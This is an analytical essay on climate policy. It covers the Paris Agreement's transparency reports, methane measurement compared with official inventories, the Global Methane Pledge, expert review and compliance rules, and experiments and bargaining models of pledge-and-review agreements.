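The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* shows that by 20 May, 38 parties had filed inventories for it, but none had filed a full report. Nearly all 38 were developed countries that publish an inventory every year. Colombia filed the first full report on 8 August, according to UNFCCC's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026). Türkiye followed, and Kazakhstan came third on 5 November, according to Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан вошёл в число первых трёх стран, представивших второй Двухгодичный доклад* (2026). Azerbaijan had also filed by 19 November, according to the news agency Report (2026).

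Four reports six weeks before a deadline is not many, but it is weak evidence about the final count because governments often file late in the year. Before the first deadline, C2ES warned in *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice* (2024) that parties were unlikely to finish their reports between the end of the annual climate conference in late November and New Year's Eve. The 2026 deadline falls just as soon after a conference. A draft decision at that conference, UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), would have invited all parties to file on time. It failed to win consensus, as Stiell confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), but the duty to report does not depend on it.

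### Recalculating a figure and measuring the gas

Outsiders can check a government's inventory by redoing the calculation, as researchers at the European Commission's EDGAR database do for every country. *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) describes EDGAR's estimates as independent, which is true in the sense that governments don't produce them. But EDGAR's researchers, like governments, start from activity data and follow IPCC guidelines. Their estimates can show that a government has left out a power station, but if a standard emission factor is too low, their estimate and the government's can agree and both be wrong.

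Which emissions an estimate covers can matter as much as how accurate it is. EDGAR, which leaves out land use such as forestry, puts global emissions in 2025 at 54.1 billion tonnes, up 0.7 percent on the year before. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) includes land use and gets 58.4 billion tonnes, a fall of about 0.1 billion, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Fossil fuel emissions rose in UNEP's estimate too, but land-use emissions fell, partly because wildfires released less. UNEP considers its estimate too uncertain to show whether the world total is rising or falling.

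The other way to check an inventory is to measure the gas itself. Measurement adds little for carbon dioxide from fuel, because companies record how much fuel they sell and chemists know how much carbon it contains. It adds more for methane, because much of it escapes through leaks and faulty equipment, which nobody records as an activity. A few sites with large leaks can release more methane than hundreds of sites in good condition.

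Researchers measure methane at a site with instruments on the ground, on aircraft and on satellites. A satellite instrument detects how much sunlight reflected from the ground is missing at the wavelengths methane absorbs, which gives the amount of methane in the column of air below. Analysts combine this amount with wind data to estimate how fast the source is emitting. Clouds can block the view, small leaks can go undetected, and a single satellite pass doesn't show whether a plume lasted an hour or a month.

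Measured methane emissions have often been well above those in official inventories. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) combined measurements at individual facilities, checked the results against aircraft data, and estimated emissions about 60 percent higher than the official US inventory. It suggested that the official methods missed releases during abnormal operation. *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation* (Shen et al., 2023) used 22 months of satellite observations and found global oil and gas methane emissions about 30 percent above the total in countries' reports to the UN.

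Underreporting on this scale can happen without dishonesty, because an official who correctly applies an outdated factor will produce it. A complete and punctual report can therefore still be badly wrong. Outsiders would face the same problem if a technology company reported its own use of computing power without an auditor.

Better measurement can also make a country's progress look worse, which gives governments a reason to avoid it. Suppose a country reported 1 million tonnes of methane in 2020 using default factors, when it really emitted 1.6 million. By 2030 it has cut emissions to 1.2 million and measures them accurately. Its true emissions have fallen by 25 percent, but its published figures show a rise of 20 percent. Inventory rules call for correcting this by recalculating the 2020 figure with the new method, but the government still has to explain to the public why its reported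 emissions for 2020 have gone up.

### The Global Methane Pledge

In 2021, governments launched the Global Methane Pledge, a promise to cut the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030. The EU and 159 countries have joined. Participants also promised to move towards the IPCC's most detailed inventory methods, which suggests the organisers knew the starting data were poor.

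The 30 percent cut is a collective target, and the pledge assigns no country a share of it. The target also covers emissions from countries outside the pledge, including China and Russia. If the participants produced half of all methane emissions and emissions elsewhere stayed level, they would have to cut their own by 60 percent.

UNEP and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, a partnership of governments and other organisations, published the first full assessment of progress in November 2025. The table uses the figures in Superinteressante's *Emissões de metano crescem, mas ainda é possível atingir objetivo até 2030* (2025). The tonnages in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages.

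| Path | Methane in 2030, million tonnes | Change from 352 million in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection made around 2020 | 383 | +9% |
| Current legislation | 369 | +5% |
| National plans carried out in full | about 324 | −8% |
| Global Methane Pledge | about 246 | −30% |

Emissions were therefore on course to rise, and even fully carrying out every national plan would achieve only about a quarter of the promised cut. The lower projection is some evidence of progress, but the assessment attributes the improvement to a weaker natural gas market as well as to new waste regulations in Europe and North America.

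UNEP's report of October 2026 found methane emissions almost unchanged in 2025. Outlook Business' *Global Methane Emissions Stay High in 2025 Despite Climate Pledges, Says Report* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency estimated methane emissions from the energy sector alone at 124 million tonnes that year and saw no global decline in fossil fuel methane.

Nobody divided the 30 percent target among countries, so the world can miss it without any one country breaking a numeric promise. An outsider can compare a country's emissions with its national plan, if it has a numeric one, but can't work out the country's share of the target from the pledge.

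### What reporting can achieve alone

Reporting works best when people fail to act mainly because they lack information, rather than a reason to act. UNEP runs a satellite system that alerts governments and companies to large methane plumes. By November 2026 it had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimates that companies could avoid more than 30 percent of methane emissions from fossil fuels at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they save. An operator that learns of a leak it can fix at no net cost may repair it without further pressure.

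The amounts are still small. UNEP says the five newest cases involved 125,000 tonnes of methane, which it equates to driving nearly 2.5 million cars for a year. It equates all 46 cases to 26 million cars. At the same number of tonnes per car, that is about 1.3 million tonnes, or roughly 1 percent of the energy sector's annual methane emissions.

Governments learn from reporting too. A ministry that compiles an inventory finds out which sources matter and which data it lacks. Colombia's second report, for example, used better methods than its first. Reports also give journalists, opposition parties and campaigners an official figure that a minister can't easily disown. Elliott (2026) used these reports to examine whether the largest economies were on track, in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*. Such figures put pressure on a government only if people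 are free to use them and the government cares what those people think.

Governments also use reports to reassure one another. A country willing to cut emissions as long as others do needs to know whether they have, and a two-year-old inventory with a known margin of error is far better evidence than a rumour. But reassurance only helps countries that are willing to cooperate. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that cut would still lose 2 units, however accurate everyone's published emissions were. The figures change a country's decision only if others respond to them, for instance by cutting less themselves or withholding money.

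A better figure does not necessarily reflect more effort. In 2026, UNEP found that the gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would deliver appeared to have narrowed, mainly because it had removed the United States' pledge from the calculation after the country left the Paris Agreement.

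## How review and renewed pledges work

After a government files its transparency report, technical experts and then other governments question it about the contents. Every five years, all the parties to the Paris Agreement assess their collective progress, and each is then supposed to submit a stronger NDC. A compliance committee follows up with governments that skip a step.

### The steps of the cycle

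UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1, from December 2018, sets the rules for expert review. The secretariat picks a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments and some international organisations. The team has two leaders, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It normally visits the country to review a party's first report, though a developing country with limited capacity can choose a remote review. The team sends its questions in advance, shows the government a draft and has up to 12 months to finish.

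The experts check whether the report follows the rules, and they consider how far the country has carried out and achieved its NDC. If the report breaks a "shall" rule, they issue a "recommendation". If it breaks a weaker rule, they issue an "encouragement". UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a developing country that uses the flexibility to submit an inventory three years old instead of two. The experts should recommend a newer inventory if the one submitted is four years old, but they should not raise the issue if it is three years old.

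The next step is the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which any party can question any other. Governments send written questions through an online platform that opens three months before a public session. The government under review should try to answer a month before the session, but it may ignore late questions and may object that a question is out of scope. At the session it gives a presentation and takes more questions, while campaigners can only watch. The secretariat then publishes the questions, the answers and a recording. If a government's report is a year late, the secretariat arranges a session anyway.

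The process is slow enough that a government that filed its first report on time could be answering questions in 2026 about its 2022 emissions.

The five-yearly assessment is called the global stocktake, and the first one ended in Dubai in 2023. Its rules are in UNFCCC decision 19/CMA.1. Officials gather evidence from governments, the IPCC, UN agencies and campaign groups. Two facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, run expert discussions and summarise them. Governments then debate the implications at the annual climate conference. Each government is supposed to use the result when it writes its next NDC and to explain how it did so.

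The compliance committee has 12 elected members who serve as individual experts. It opens a case when a party has failed to submit an NDC or a mandatory report, or has not taken part in the multilateral questioning. It can talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend an action plan and issue "findings of fact", but it cannot impose penalties. Its members can disagree even about publishing names, as the committee's handling of the 12 silent governments in July 2026 showed.

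| Step | Who acts | What they may examine | What they may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Experts from the UNFCCC roster | Whether the report follows the rules; progress on the NDC | That the pledge, policies or financial support are inadequate |
| Multilateral questioning | Any other party | Progress on the NDC; climate finance | No joint conclusion, only a record |
| Global stocktake | All parties, with expert facilitators | Collective progress towards the Paris goals | Anything about a single party |
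| New NDC | The government itself | The stocktake and its own plans | Nobody else approves the pledge |
| Compliance committee | 12 elected experts | Whether a party submitted what it owed and took part | That the content of a pledge is inadequate |

### Whether anyone may call a pledge inadequate

No body in the Paris system may formally judge a single country's pledge inadequate. The rules bar the expert teams from reviewing the "adequacy or appropriateness" of an NDC and from making political judgments. The stocktake must have "no individual Party focus". In the multilateral session, a government could ask why another's target is so low, but the other government could decline to answer because the session covers progress on the existing NDC.

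Each NDC must go further than the last, but it is less clear who enforces this rule. Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland write in *Understanding Pledge and Review* that the compliance committee is meant to ensure that pledges don't backslide. Under the 2018 rules, it is hard to see how it could. When the committee opens a case over a missing pledge, it is not allowed to address the pledge's content. It could examine backsliding if a government referred itself, but a government that had weakened its own target would have little reason to do so. A party could therefore submit a weaker NDC on time, with all the required information, and face no official finding against it.

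Outsiders are free to judge individual countries' pledges, as Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen do with their warming scores, and any minister can publicly criticise another country's target. One reasonable argument for this division of labour is that the official process gets nearly every country to accept some scrutiny by limiting itself to facts, which critics can then use elsewhere. But a government can dismiss a campaign group or a rival as biased much more easily than it could dismiss a panel of experts it had helped to choose. Raiser and colleagues consider the ban on judging individual pledges one of the two main weaknesses of the Paris review, alongside a shortage of resources.

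### The renewal round of 2025

Parties owed new NDCs, with targets for 2035, in 2025, but most were late. Only 64 of 195 parties had submitted one by the end of September, the cut-off for the UN's annual synthesis of pledges, according to Hindustan Times' *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action* (2025). China and the EU had announced targets or a range but had not formally filed them, and India was still waiting for cabinet approval. The president of COP30, that year's climate conference, admitted to being "frustrated" with the delays, as reported in TerraDaily's *Brazil 'frustrated' with delays in COP climate commitments* (2025).

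Filing picked up just before and during the conference. AllAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025) counts 113 parties that had filed by 9 November. Of the 49 added since September, 28 were the EU and its member states, which file a single joint NDC. UNDP, the UN's development agency, found that 53 parties filed during November, while more than 50 that had expected to file at the conference postponed until 2026 for political and operational reasons. At the end of 2025, Argentina and India were the only G20 members without a new pledge.

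| Date | Parties with a new NDC | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 30% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 69% |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 78% |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | 71% |

The final row combines figures from Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) and The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The share of emissions fell while the number of parties rose, most likely because the United States had left the agreement and was no longer counted. About 40 of the 194 remaining parties had still not submitted a pledge eight months after the end of the year in which it was due.

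Four-fifths of governments eventually renewed a pledge, a respectable result given that there was no penalty for refusing. But because of the delay, the 2025 synthesis, which is meant to show governments what everyone has promised before they meet, covered less than a third of emissions. The UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, conceded in Dawn's *World far off track to meet climate goals, says UN* that it gave "quite a limited picture". The burst of filing in November suggests that an approaching summit, where ministers would have to explain a missing pledge in person, influenced some governments more than the formal timetable did.

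Most governments that filed NDCs mentioned the stocktake. In the 2025 synthesis, 88 percent of parties reported that it had informed their NDCs and 80 percent explained how, according to IISD's *Ahead of COP 30 UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs*. UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026), which covers 143 parties as of June 2026, puts the shares at 90 and 83 percent. About three-quarters of parties discussed the stocktake in connection with cutting emissions, 29 percent with adapting to climate change and 8 percent with the damage it causes.

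These shares don't show that the stocktake changed any party's target. The rules on NDCs require parties to explain how the stocktake informed them, but a government can write that explanation after it has settled on a target. A study of 75 NDCs by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), distinguishes pledges that explicitly cite the stocktake from those that only cover the same themes, such as renewable energy. Even an explicit citation is weak evidence of influence, since a government expanding solar power because it is cheap can cite the stocktake too. The evidence would be stronger if a government had published a draft target before the stocktake, then raised it afterwards and given the stocktake as its reason.

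### Grading pledges in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what governments would have pledged under a Paris Agreement without review, but an experiment can compare groups that play with review and groups that play without it. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five.

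Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. They could keep the chips as money or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip of either colour paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the risk of that loss by 2 percentage points, so the risk reached zero at 100.

Once a group had passed 50 chips, each additional red chip was worth €0.45 to every member, through a €0.05 payment and a reduction of 2 percentage points in the chance of losing €20. A student who contributed one therefore lost €0.55, while the group gained €1.25 overall. Including the fixed €19 each student received, everyone would end up with €24 if they all contributed everything and €14.50 if they all contributed nothing.

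The students chose a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone saw everyone else's choices after each stage. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), as in German schools. They did this before contributing, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

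In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading before or after the contributions raised students' proposed targets by about 13 chips, from an average of 79 without review. Pledges also rose, though the evidence for that was weaker. When grading came before or between the contributions, students' contributions were not statistically distinguishable from those in groups without review.

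Grading at the end did best, with contributions 19 percent higher than without review, which would cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 percent. That would be a valuable improvement if real, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.11). That version had only ten groups, with contributions ranging from 25 to 95 chips. The experiment is better evidence that review raises promises than that it has little effect on contributions, because a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

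Grades given at the end came too late to change anyone's contribution, so any benefit must have come from students expecting to be graded. The regressions also suggest that expectations mattered, since groups with higher targets made higher pledges and students who expected more of others gave more themselves.

Before anyone had contributed, students gave better grades to those who pledged more. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. A review that compares results with pledges can therefore punish a generous pledge. In Tørstad and Wiborg's model, this leads a cautious government to pledge less.

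Openness also discouraged some players from contributing. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 members per group gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups. Their teammates saw this and gave less in the second stage. Accurate reports can reassure willing partners, as discussed in the previous section, but they can also show them that others are free-riding.

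### Adding penalties and reputation

A newer experiment lets participants stay out of the agreement, as governments can. For *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) recruited 371 people from the National University of Singapore's participant pool to play online in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, a player chose an output *q* between 0 and 40 and earned 12*q*, unless a disaster wiped out the round's earnings. If the group's total output was *Q*, each player faced a disaster with probability (*Q*/100)², capped at 1. Expected earnings were therefore 12*q* × (1 − (*Q*/100)²).

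Each player earns more by producing a little more, but all three share the added risk. If each considers only their own earnings, they each produce 25.8 units and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The group's expected earnings would be highest, by about 24 percent, if each produced 19.2 units, and the risk would be 33 percent.

The first three rounds had no agreement and served as a baseline. After that, some groups continued without one. Others made pledges every three rounds, voted on them and then decided individually whether to join. A third set did the same but fined members 8 currency units for each unit of output above their pledge and shared the money among the members. In half of the groups of each kind, players also awarded one another reputation points, and the player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name. This two-by-three design has six versions.

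| Version | Average output | Joined | Pledged below their baseline | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | | | |
| No pledges, with reputation points | 23.2 | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges, with reputation points | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges and fines, with reputation points | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

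None of the agreements reduced output. Most people joined and nearly all of them kept their pledges, but the average pledge was between 25.4 and 26.3 units, which was more than people were producing anyway. A reviewer who checked only compliance would have judged the agreements a success.

The fines would have been large enough to bring output down to the best level for the group if everyone had joined and pledged low output, but players could avoid them by pledging high output or staying out. Fines improved compliance, but there was little room for improvement. Reputation points failed for a different reason. Players gave fewer points to those who produced more, but losing points didn't lead anyone to produce less later. Without fines, less ambitious pledges even earned players more points. Reputation points also seemed to make ambitious pledges rarer, though that result is not statistically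 significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Other experiments suggest that penalties can work when nobody can escape them. Del Ponte and colleagues describe one by Tyran and Feld, in which a vote to introduce a high penalty bound the whole group and contributions rose. In another, by Cherry and McEvoy, players put down deposits and the agreement took effect only if everyone joined, which also raised contributions. Under the Paris Agreement, a government can either choose an easy target or leave, as the Singapore players did.

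Del Ponte and colleagues list Lippert and Tremewan's *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (2021) among the experiments that enforce commitments automatically and in full. Such experiments can show how people bargain when every pledge is certain to be kept, but not whether review leads people to keep voluntary pledges.

### The ratchet effect

The Paris cycle is supposed to work like a ratchet, with each pledge higher than the one before. That gives a government a reason to start low, because a high pledge today raises what others will expect next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and they also see it in workplaces when employees hold back because a good year would raise their quota.

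Suppose a government would ideally cut emissions by 20 percent in each of two periods, and that its loss grows with the square of any departure from 20. With no other constraint, it pledges 20 both times. If a rule requires the later pledge to be at least 5 points higher than the earlier one, the government chooses the first pledge *p* to minimise (*p* − 20)² + (*p* + 5 − 20)², which gives *p* = 17.5 and a second pledge of 22.5.

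The pledges now rise, as they were meant to, but they still add up to 40. The rule only moves some of the effort from the first period to the second, which leaves more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in the meantime. A government that gave the second period half as much weight, perhaps because it expected to be out of office by then, would start at 18.3. If clean technology were getting cheaper fast enough for the government to want 25 percent in the second period anyway, the rule would change nothing. The ratchet effect is therefore the biggest problem where cuts are not getting much easier.

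The Paris rule is also much less strict than the one in this example, because nobody has the authority to decide that a new NDC is weaker than the last one. That weakens both the ratchet and the reason to start with a low pledge. Governments could still have a reason to start low if voters or other governments treat each pledge as the minimum for the next.

Gallier and Sturm (2021) studied this problem experimentally in *The ratchet effect in social dilemmas*. Alt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a minimum contribution for everyone could counteract it, an approach similar to the common commitments that Schmidt and Ockenfels tested. The Singapore experiment had no such minimum, and players could raise or lower their pledges every three rounds. Their output rose gradually over the game with or without pledges, so repeated chances to pledge did not by themselves make players more ambitious.

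### How far students can stand in for governments

The experiments may understate what review can do in some respects. The Singapore participants earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars, about 8 US dollars, for half an hour of anonymous play. A government deciding whether to close coal mines has far more at stake and must deal with the same countries for decades. A bad grade from a stranger also does less harm than a public failure that the opposition can use at the next election. Neither experiment included lengthy face-to-face talks, which may also help, since free conversation tends to improve cooperation in games of this kind.

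Other differences suggest the opposite. The students could see exactly what everyone had contributed and compare pledges easily, whereas governments state their pledges in different units and report years late. Each group had three or five players, while the Paris Agreement has 194 parties, and free-riding usually gets worse as groups grow. Barrett and Dannenberg add that when some countries cut their emissions, polluting production can move to countries that don't.

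The experiments are more useful for showing how a scheme can fail even in favourable conditions than for forecasting the results of climate policy. This applies both to the 19 percent gain and to the absence of any gain in Singapore. If three people with perfect information can agree to pledges that require nothing of them, and then keep those pledges, high compliance among governments is not enough to show that an agreement works.

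Evidence from real governments is more mixed. Raiser and colleagues screened 3,552 papers and drew on 78 to study five other systems of international review: one each for trade, monetary policy and labour standards, and two for human rights. They found that review by experts helps governments learn, while review by other governments puts more political pressure on them. The labour system combines both, as the Paris Agreement does, but the research on it doesn't settle whether combining them delivers both benefits. Overall, review on its own gave states few incentives to make major policy changes. The study did not weight papers by the quality of their methods, so this is a fair summary of what researchers believe rather than a measured effect.

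Four of the five systems also lacked the resources to review every country properly. The exception was the International Monetary Fund, which sends its own staff to collect information. The Paris system already shows signs of the same lack of resources. According to its 2026 guidance for reviewers, the UNFCCC secretariat has been unable to update its handbook for inventory reviews because of "resource constraints".

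Campaign groups could do some of this work. In the human rights systems, they file their own reports alongside the government's and press ministers at home to carry out the recommendations. The UN's human rights committees began involving these groups after governments had set the committees up, so the Paris Agreement's bodies could probably do something similar. A modest start would be to let campaigners submit written questions to governments, which would leave the ban on judging pledges in place.

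## Who joins and how much they promise

An agreement to cut emissions achieves more when more countries join and when each promises to cut more than it would have anyway. But a demanding agreement gives countries a reason to stay out, while an easy one can attract almost every country without changing much. Economists therefore distinguish narrow, deep agreements, where a few countries accept large cuts, from broad, shallow ones, where many accept small cuts. They usually describe Kyoto as narrow and deep and Paris as broad and shallow.

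### A ten-country example

The ten countries in the first section could only choose whether to cut. In the following example, which is the author's own, each country also chooses how much to cut. A cut of *x* units costs the country *x*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Every unit a country cuts brings each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1.

A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, the point where the cost of cutting slightly more equals its own benefit. If all ten do this, the world total is 10. But each unit is worth 10 to the ten countries together, so they would do best if each cut 10 units, for a total of 100. Each country's benefit minus its cost would then be 100 − 50 = 50, compared with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 when each acts alone.

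That agreement would probably collapse because any one country would gain so much by leaving. If one left, the other nine would do best as a group by cutting 9 units each. The country that left would go back to cutting 1 unit and gain 81.5 instead of 50.

Now suppose the members demand less of one another. Each gives the benefits of every other member a weight *w*, from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (valuing them as much as its own). With *k* members, each member cuts 1 + (*k* − 1)*w* units, and each outsider still cuts 1.

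Each member makes an extra cut of *y* = (*k* − 1)*w*. If one member leaves, the world total falls by 2*y*. Half of that is the leaver's own extra cut, and the other half comes from the remaining members, who each cut *w* less because they have one fewer partner to consider. The leaver saves *y* + *y*²/2 in costs, so it gains nothing by leaving if 2*y* is at least *y* + *y*²/2, or equivalently if (*k* − 1)*w* is at most 2.

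| Weight on other members | Members who stay | Cut per member | World total, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 3 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.45 | 14.5 |

With full weight, only three countries stay. They gain 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders gain 15.5 each. With a weight of 0.1, all ten stay and cuts total 19 units, though no country cuts as much as 2. Each country then gains about 17.2, so all are better off than under the three-country agreement.

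But shallower terms help only while they bring in new members. At a weight of 2/9, all ten countries would still stay in, and they would cut 30 units in total. A lower weight would reduce those cuts without adding members. At 0.05, the agreement would still include every country but would achieve less than the deep agreement would with three members.

The narrow agreement also does better if some countries would join on any terms. If five would, they each cut 5 units at full weight, and the world total rises to 30. The five would be slightly better off than under the broad agreement with a weight of 0.1, with a payoff of 17.5 each instead of 17.2.

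### Harstad's model of pledge and review

The example takes the weight as given. Bård Harstad, an economist at the University of Oslo, tried to derive it from the way governments bargain. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, set out a game with the following order of moves:

1. Each country decides whether to join, without knowing what the others will decide.
2. Each member proposes a cut for itself only, without seeing the other proposals.
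3. The members learn how much a delay would cost each of them at that moment.
4. Each member accepts or rejects the whole package. If anyone rejects it, they all wait and return to step 2.
5. If everyone accepts, the pledges hold for a fixed number of years. During that time, each country decides for itself how much to invest in renewable energy.
6. When the period ends, the members pledge again.

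The second step distinguishes this from the bargaining that produced Kyoto, where governments negotiated everyone's cuts together and could trade concessions. Economists often model such negotiations with the Nash bargaining solution, the package that maximises the product of the parties' gains. For identical countries, this solution gives the same result as a weight of 1.

If every member knew exactly how much a delay would harm the others, each country would pledge only what it would have done alone. Any country could lower its pledge a little, because the others would rather accept a slightly worse package than wait for a better one. All of them would have the same reason to do this, so no other outcome would be stable.

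Uncertainty about how urgently each government wants a deal prevents this. Elections, budget crises and other business affect that urgency, and occasionally a government will be in no hurry at all. It may then reject a package that disappoints it only slightly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 100 to each of two countries, and that each would lose an unpredictable amount between 0 and 4 from a delay, with all amounts equally likely. Country A trims its pledge, so country B loses 0.1. B rejects the package if it would lose less than 0.1 by waiting, which has a 2.5 percent chance. A loses 2 on average from a delay, so trimming its pledge gives it an expected loss of 0.05. That is half the harm to B, so A acts as if it gave B's benefit a weight of 0.5. If each country always lost between 1 and 3 from a delay, B would never reject the package over 0.1, and A could trim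 its pledge without risking a delay.

For identical countries, Harstad's formula is *w* = *f*(0) × *E*, with costs of delay measured relative to their average. *f*(0) is the probability density at a cost of zero, which measures how likely another country is to be almost indifferent to waiting. *E* is the cost the pledging country should expect from a delay in that case. In the invented example, *f*(0) is 0.5 and *E* is 1.

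The weight cannot exceed 0.5 if the countries' costs are unrelated and follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Such a distribution runs from zero to at most twice the average, and the density at its edge is at most 0.5, the density of a flat distribution. When countries differ, each gives more weight to patient partners, who are more likely to hold out for a better deal. It gives less weight to partners who tend to be patient when it is, because a delay then does it little harm.

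The resulting pledges are inefficient because every government counts its own benefit in full and discounts everyone else's. All of them would gain if they raised their pledges together. In the ten-country example with a weight of 0.1, one extra unit from every country would cost each country 2.4 and bring it a benefit of 10. But a government in this game can propose only its own pledge, so it cannot offer to do more if the others do too.

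### Membership, enforcement and the length of pledges

Harstad finds that the number of members is the largest whole number no greater than 1 + 2/*w*, the same condition as in the example. Until every country has joined, a lower weight raises total cuts because it brings in more members and, apart from rounding, doesn't reduce what each one cuts. But with fixed membership, he finds that pledge and review produces smaller cuts, less investment in renewables and lower welfare than Kyoto-style bargaining.

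Pledge and review works better when there are many potential members and few would join regardless of the terms. Harstad thinks both conditions held more strongly by Paris than at Kyoto. Emerging economies had grown enough for their contributions to matter, and seven industrialised countries, including Canada, Japan and Russia, had declined to take targets for Kyoto's second period.

Harstad also roughly calculates that if the 195 countries in the Paris Agreement just satisfy the condition for staying, the weight is about 1/97. In that case, participants would prefer pledge and review only if no more than 28 countries were committed to joining regardless. Kyoto had 37 countries with targets, and the EU had 28 members at the time of the paper. But he derived the weight from the 195 members, so it can't be evidence for why 195 countries joined.

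In the model, countries that already have targets want to switch to pledge and review earlier than is best for the world, because they want others to share the work. Countries without targets want to switch later than is best. With the same rough numbers, countries without targets would favour the broad agreement only if fewer than 21 countries were committed to the narrow one. This fits developing countries' preference for extending Kyoto, which exempted them from targets.

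Harstad considers the case where members abandon the agreement for good as soon as one of them breaks its pledge. That member benefits from everyone else's cuts for one more period without making its own, then loses the gains from cooperation. In the simplest version, keeping the pledge is worthwhile if *w* ≤ 2δ, where δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. A government must therefore value the next period at least half as much as the current one if the weight *w* is 1, but only a twentieth as much if it is 0.1.

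Shallow pledges can therefore hold without legal force, while a deep agreement may need it to make members lose more by defecting. This fits the record, since Kyoto's targets were legally binding and those under Paris are not. The threat to abandon the agreement if a member defects is less convincing, because carrying it out would also hurt the members that kept their word. The result still holds if the punishment is shorter or only probable, but it needs some prospect of punishment.

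A country that has built a lot of renewable capacity will face demands for a larger pledge next time, so it invests less as the renewal date approaches. Longer pledge periods reduce this problem, known as the ratchet effect, but they also make countries wait longer before they can promise more based on what they have built. In the model, the best length depends on neither the weight nor the number of members, which Harstad connects to the five-year periods in both Kyoto and Paris. This is the weakest of the matches between the model and the agreements, because Kyoto's second period was eight years and the pledges due in 2025 contain targets for 2035, although governments must renew them every five years.

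### Assumptions and objections

Harstad's model treats countries as identical except in their energy needs and initial stock of renewables. It assumes that each tonne of emissions avoided brings the same benefit, however many others are avoided, and that costs rise with the square of the cut. In a revised version, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2020) clarifies that the model describes developed countries that neither pay one another nor make the conditional pledges common among developing countries. He reports that his results hold under ten generalisations, including different timings and pledges stated as emission taxes.

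Several scholars expected little of the Paris design. The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called pledge and review "completely inadequate" in 2015. The political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer feared that governments would use the agreement's vagueness to limit what they did. Harstad agrees that any given group of countries will pledge too little. He adds that easier terms might bring in enough other countries to make up for the low pledges, depending on how many were staying out because the terms were hard.

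Kyoto is a poor test of whether demanding targets deter countries from joining. Developing countries had no targets because governments had agreed to exempt them, which is little evidence of whether they would have refused demanding ones. Kyoto's targets were also probably not very demanding. The average cut was about 5 percent, and when Russia accepted its target, the collapse of Soviet industry had already reduced its emissions far below their 1990 level.

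The model has a more serious problem with later rounds of pledges. In the model, governments give weight to others only because someone might reject the package. Before the Paris conference, a country unhappy with the pledges could have refused to adopt the agreement, much as a few governments did in Copenhagen. But nobody approves an NDC today, so a government that trims its 2035 target does not risk restarting the negotiations. By the model's logic, the weight given to others should then fall to zero. Governments may still care about their reputation, their voters or their trading partners, but Harstad's explanation does not cover those motives.

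Another paper, by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, offers a rival explanation, attributing large memberships and weak enforcement to politicians' interest in re-election. Harstad defends his own model by arguing that it accounts for five features of Kyoto and Paris together: the bargaining procedure, the membership, the switch between procedures, the length of the pledges and their legal status. But two agreements are very few observations for a theory with this many parts, and he knew all five features when he wrote it.

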